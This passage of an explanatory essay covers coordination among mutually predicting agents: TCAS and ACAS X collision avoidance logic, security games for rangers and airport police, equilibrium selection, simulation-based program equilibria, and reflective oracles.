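
Even when the TCAS units on two aircraft give compatible instructions, the pilots may not follow them. In January 2001, a year and a half before the Überlingen collision, a controller in Japan told a Boeing 747 to descend just as its TCAS was instructing it to climb. The crew descended, and so did the crew of a DC-10, who were following their own TCAS instruction. Violent last-second manoeuvres prevented a collision but injured 100 people on the Boeing.

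Pilots must now follow TCAS even if the controller has ordered the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path and is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft. Each crew can therefore rely on the other to follow TCAS, without wondering what a controller has told them.

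The weak point is that the controller doesn't know the rule has come into force until the crew reports, and may keep issuing orders. Some countries now send TCAS instructions to controllers' screens automatically, but there are no international procedures for how controllers should use them. Pilots also sometimes ignore TCAS because they believe they can see the other aircraft, when they may be looking at a different one.

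Version 7.1 of the TCAS software allows for disobedience by checking whether its own aircraft is moving as instructed. It doesn't need to model why a crew might disobey. If one crew is going the wrong way, the software reverses the instruction to the crew that is complying, provided at least ten seconds have passed since the first instruction and at least four remain before the closest approach. Unlike the earlier version in use over Überlingen, it can also reverse an instruction when the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other in height. EUROCONTROL counts eight more similar encounters in European airspace in the five years after the Überlingen collision.

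### What ACAS X changes

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces most of the hand-written rules with a large table. Its designers calculate the table in advance by working backwards from possible collisions. The table lists a penalty for each instruction in each situation. In flight, the system looks up the penalties, weights them by how likely each possible position of the two aircraft is, and picks the instruction with the lowest weighted penalty.

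The model behind the table represents uncertainty more realistically than TCAS does, but it models the other aircraft no more deeply. It assumes that the other aircraft speeds up, slows down, climbs and descends at random. ACAS X keeps the messages and tie-break from TCAS because the two systems will operate in the same airspace for many years. When a message arrives, ACAS X adds a very large penalty to every instruction that conflicts with it.

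Most of the added sophistication concerns the system's own pilot. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, describes an early version of the approach. The simulated pilot has a one-in-six chance of starting to respond each second, for an average delay of five seconds. About a third of such pilots would still not have responded after five seconds, the delay that TCAS treats as fixed. The program uses the aircraft's vertical speed to update the probability that the pilot is responding. In one version, a pilot who receives a new instruction may keep following the old one for a while. The program then orders reversals in more situations, to leave time for the change.

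EUROCONTROL reports simulations in which ACAS Xa, the airliner version, was 16–24% safer than TCAS when both crews followed instructions and about 47% safer when one did not. It also issued about 60% fewer instructions. TCAS did better when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and were between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. Airlines had not yet flown with ACAS Xa when EUROCONTROL published these results. The European Union (2025) adopted a regulation in February 2025 that allows either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers.

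When two aircraft avoid each other by climbing or descending, they should always go in opposite directions, but the right combination of turns depends on how they meet. They should both turn the same way, such as right, if they meet head-on, and opposite ways if one is overtaking the other. The best combination is less obvious when their paths cross, so ACAS Xu, a version for drones that can order turns, uses a second table just to choose its message. Messages this short work only if the designers have already worked out which actions go together.

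### When the other aircraft cannot reply

If only one aircraft has TCAS, its pilot can still receive instructions, provided the other aircraft's transponder reports its height. But the other pilot gets no message and may dodge in the same direction. Version 7.1 also reverses its instruction if the other aircraft climbs or descends with it. In this case TCAS has to estimate what the other aircraft will do from its movements, which is one reason for the gap between the 8-fold and 62-fold reductions in risk.

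TCAS cannot detect an aircraft that isn't sending a transponder signal. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the Boeing. Both aircraft had TCAS, but the Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing. As a result, the Boeing's TCAS couldn't detect the Embraer, and the Embraer's own TCAS was on standby. ACAS Xa warns the pilot if the transponder unexpectedly goes into standby.

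Small drones will make one-sided encounters more common. ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for these drones, exchanges no messages with airliners, whose systems cannot detect the drones, so the drone has to do all the avoiding. This needs no recursion either, because the airliner does not react to the drone, and the drone can plan around it at depth 0.

### Announcing a policy to an adversary

A ranger team can benefit from being predictable if poachers can predict only the probability that it will patrol each place. A message revealing where the rangers are actually going would help the poachers.

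Suppose one team of rangers guards the north and south of a park and can patrol only one area each day. A poacher earns 8 from a successful day in the north, 4 in the south, and nothing if the rangers are there. The park loses 10 if the poacher succeeds in the north and 2 in the south. If both sides try to outguess each other, they never settle on where to go. The rangers go north to protect the more valuable animals, so the poacher goes south, so the rangers go south, so the poacher goes north.

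Suppose the rangers now commit to patrolling the north on a fraction *x* of days, chosen at random. A poacher who knows *x* expects to gain 8(1 − *x*) in the north and 4*x* in the south, and so prefers the south whenever *x* is above two-thirds. At 70%, the poacher goes south and the park loses 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 a day on average, compared with 2 if the rangers guarded the north every day. As in the helper-AI problem, depth 1 is enough for the side that commits. Thinking harder doesn't help the poacher, because no one can work out from the policy where the rangers will be tomorrow.

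The benefit depends on the poacher reading the policy correctly. A poacher who watches for ten days and sees the rangers go north on six or fewer will conclude that the north is the better choice. If the rangers' true rate of going north is 70%, this happens 35% of the time.

| Days in the north | Loss if the poacher goes south | Loss if the poacher goes north | Average loss if the poacher watches for ten days |
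|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.40 | 3.00 | 1.96 |
| 75% | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.72 |
| 80% | 1.60 | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| 83.3% | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The policy that looks best in theory is the worst of the four against this observer. At 83.3%, the rangers lose the same amount wherever the poacher goes, so they don't need to predict the poacher. They lose only 0.27 more than they would under the 70% policy at its best.

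Game theorists call this kind of problem a *security game*, and police and rangers have used the idea. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to randomise vehicle checkpoints on the approach roads and dog patrols in the terminals. Attacks on airports are so rare that it is hard to tell how much safer this made the airport. Milind Tambe, whose group developed ARMOR, worked with James Pita and others on experiments in which people played the attacker. Defences that allowed for attackers' mistakes and limited observation did better than those designed for a perfectly informed, perfectly rational attacker.

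Poaching is common enough to measure. A related program, PAWS, predicts where poachers will set snares and plans patrols accordingly. In field tests in Uganda and Cambodia, which Lily Xu and colleagues reported in 2020, rangers found more signs of poaching in areas the program had rated high-risk than in those rated low-risk. These results are good evidence for the forecasts, which come from records of past poaching and need only depth 0. The tests provide little evidence about commitment because they did not measure whether poachers learned the patrol policy and moved.

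### Committing among colleagues

Commitment also works between protectors, but whoever commits first can abuse it. Suppose one of the two guards announces its correction and cannot change it. If it cares only about its own loss, its best announcement is 1.38, which leaves its partner to correct 6.90. Together they correct 8.28, less than the 8.89 they correct at equilibrium, and their combined loss from error and effort rises from 12.3 to 18.3.

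If the designer instead has the first guard announce 8, the two guards succeed in the same way as the depth-0 and depth-1 pair, but without relying on luck. In the AI teams of Srinivasan and colleagues, the manager made this kind of commitment on the team's behalf by designating a safety lead.

The harder an announcement is to reverse, the more the partner can rely on it. A partner that suspects the first guard might change its plan has to predict the new plan, and the regress starts again.

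### Solving for the equilibrium

The guards could also use algebra to find the correction directly, instead of working through an endless series of forecasts level by level. Putting the same correction *a* on both sides of the best-response formula gives *a* = (E − *a*)/(1 + c), so *a* = E/(2 + c), or 4.44 with the usual numbers.

This assumes that the partner has done the same algebra. If the partner is at depth 0, the pair overshoots. Calculating an equilibrium can also be slow in large games, although it is much easier when one side's gain is the other's loss.

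Having several equilibria is a worse problem, because two agents can then fail even if both solve the game correctly. Suppose the drivers on the narrow road crash if both swerve or neither does, and each loses 100 points in a crash and 1 point for swerving. There are two equilibria in which only one driver swerves, and a third in which each swerves with probability 49.5% and they crash about half the time. Two copies of the same program, with nothing to tell them apart, can only play the third. They would need something to decide which one swerves, such as the TCAS address or a rule that the car going downhill gives way.

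The rescue crews have a similar difficulty. Suppose both know for certain that a climber needs help. Both going is an equilibrium, worth 1 to each crew, and so is both staying, worth 0. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, whose 1988 book is the standard work on choosing among equilibria, distinguished the equilibrium with the better payoffs from the one that is safer when you are unsure what the other player will do. Here both going has the better payoffs, but both staying is safer, because going is worthwhile only for a crew that is at least two-thirds sure the other will go. If one crew's software picks the better equilibrium and the other's picks the safer one, the first crew goes out alone, even though neither program has made an error. Their designers needed to agree on a selection rule beforehand, and if they could do that, they could probably have agreed on who should do what.

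### Simulations that stop

Two programs that each simulate the other before acting will never finish. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simple solution, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes and extends. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its simulated action. The simulated program may start a simulation of its own, but eventually one of them cooperates without simulating, and the result passes back up the chain.

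Each run has a probability ε of being the last, so the average number of runs in a chain, counting the first, is 1/ε. At ε = 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and about 8% of chains exceed 50.

Suppose two network operators each decide whether to filter out harmful traffic. Filtering costs an operator 3 and benefits both of them by 2, so each would rather leave it to the other, and in the ordinary equilibrium neither filters. Now let one operator use Oesterheld's program. If the other filters with probability *q*, the program filters with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. The other operator's payoff is

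2(ε + (1 − ε)*q*) − *q* = 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*q*

The payoff rises with *q* as long as ε is below one-half, so the operator does best by always filtering, which yields 1. An operator who never filters gets only 2ε, or 0.1. A smaller ε leaves less to exploit but makes the chains longer.

Simulation requires only that the other program can run, while other approaches require more. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself stops cooperating if somebody rewrites one line of either program. A program that looks for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate may find none if the other is a large neural network.

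With three players, though, the original version may never finish. Each run starts two simulations unless it hits the ε case, so at ε = 0.05 it starts 1.9 new runs on average, and the expected number of runs nearly doubles at each step. Simulating only one of the other players, chosen at random, does not always work either. If player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 is the culprit or is punishing player 3 for defecting earlier, and so doesn't know whom to punish.

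Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise, it simulates all the players but gives each simulation a shortened list, so the count falls with each level of simulation and the process always ends. They prove that programs of this kind can sustain almost any outcome that gives every player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Without the shared list, some of those outcomes cannot be sustained.

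A program that is sure to end can still take a long time. With three players and a count of 10, a program that recalculated everything would make about a million runs. If it could store and reuse results, it would need only about 30.

Stopping the regress also doesn't determine which agent does what. Copying works for the network operators, who should both do the same thing, but the drivers on the narrow road should do different things. Suppose each driver's program swerves in the ε case and otherwise simulates the other and does the opposite. Each driver's simulation then stops at a random depth, and they crash about half the time. If they share the random list, their simulations always stop at the same depth and they always crash, unless they also use the list to decide which of them swerves.

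All of this is still theory. The programs must see each other's code and be sure that it is the code actually in use, which rivals seldom allow and attackers never do. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could be prompts that people write for language models. Prompts would be easy to exchange, but if each run of the model took five seconds, an average chain at ε = 0.05 would take more than a minute and a half.

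### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a more abstract solution in 2015. They imagine a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about programs, such as "will this program output 1 with probability greater than one-half?" The programs can also ask the oracle questions, including questions about each other.

The oracle can avoid paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly at the threshold. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is false. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can answer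 every such question consistently.

Players who use the oracle to predict each other and then choose their best responses play an equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, the oracle's answers are consistent only if both players choose heads half the time. The players don't count levels of recursion, because each player's forecast of the others already takes their forecasts into account.

Later work extends this to players who have to learn. In 2025, Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Taylor used reflective oracles to construct a set of strategies that contains every strategy an ordinary program could follow, as well as the best replies of players who are unsure which strategy in the set they face. A set of ordinary programs alone would not contain its own best replies, because an ordinary program generally cannot calculate the best reply to such a wide mixture. Players with suitable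 beliefs over the larger set can learn to predict each other, which Nachbar had shown to be difficult. Also in 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google described idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everyone else's. Two such agents running similar programs can treat their own choices as evidence about each other's, and may cooperate where conventional agents would not.

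Reflective oracles do not remove the problem of choosing an equilibrium. On the narrow road, one consistent oracle has the first driver swerve and another has the second driver swerve, so the drivers are safe only if they consult the same one. Reflective oracles are also much further from practical use than Oesterheld's program, which a programmer could write in a few lines. No computer can run an exact reflective oracle. A program can produce guesses that eventually converge on one, but in general nobody can tell how long that will take or how close the current guess is.
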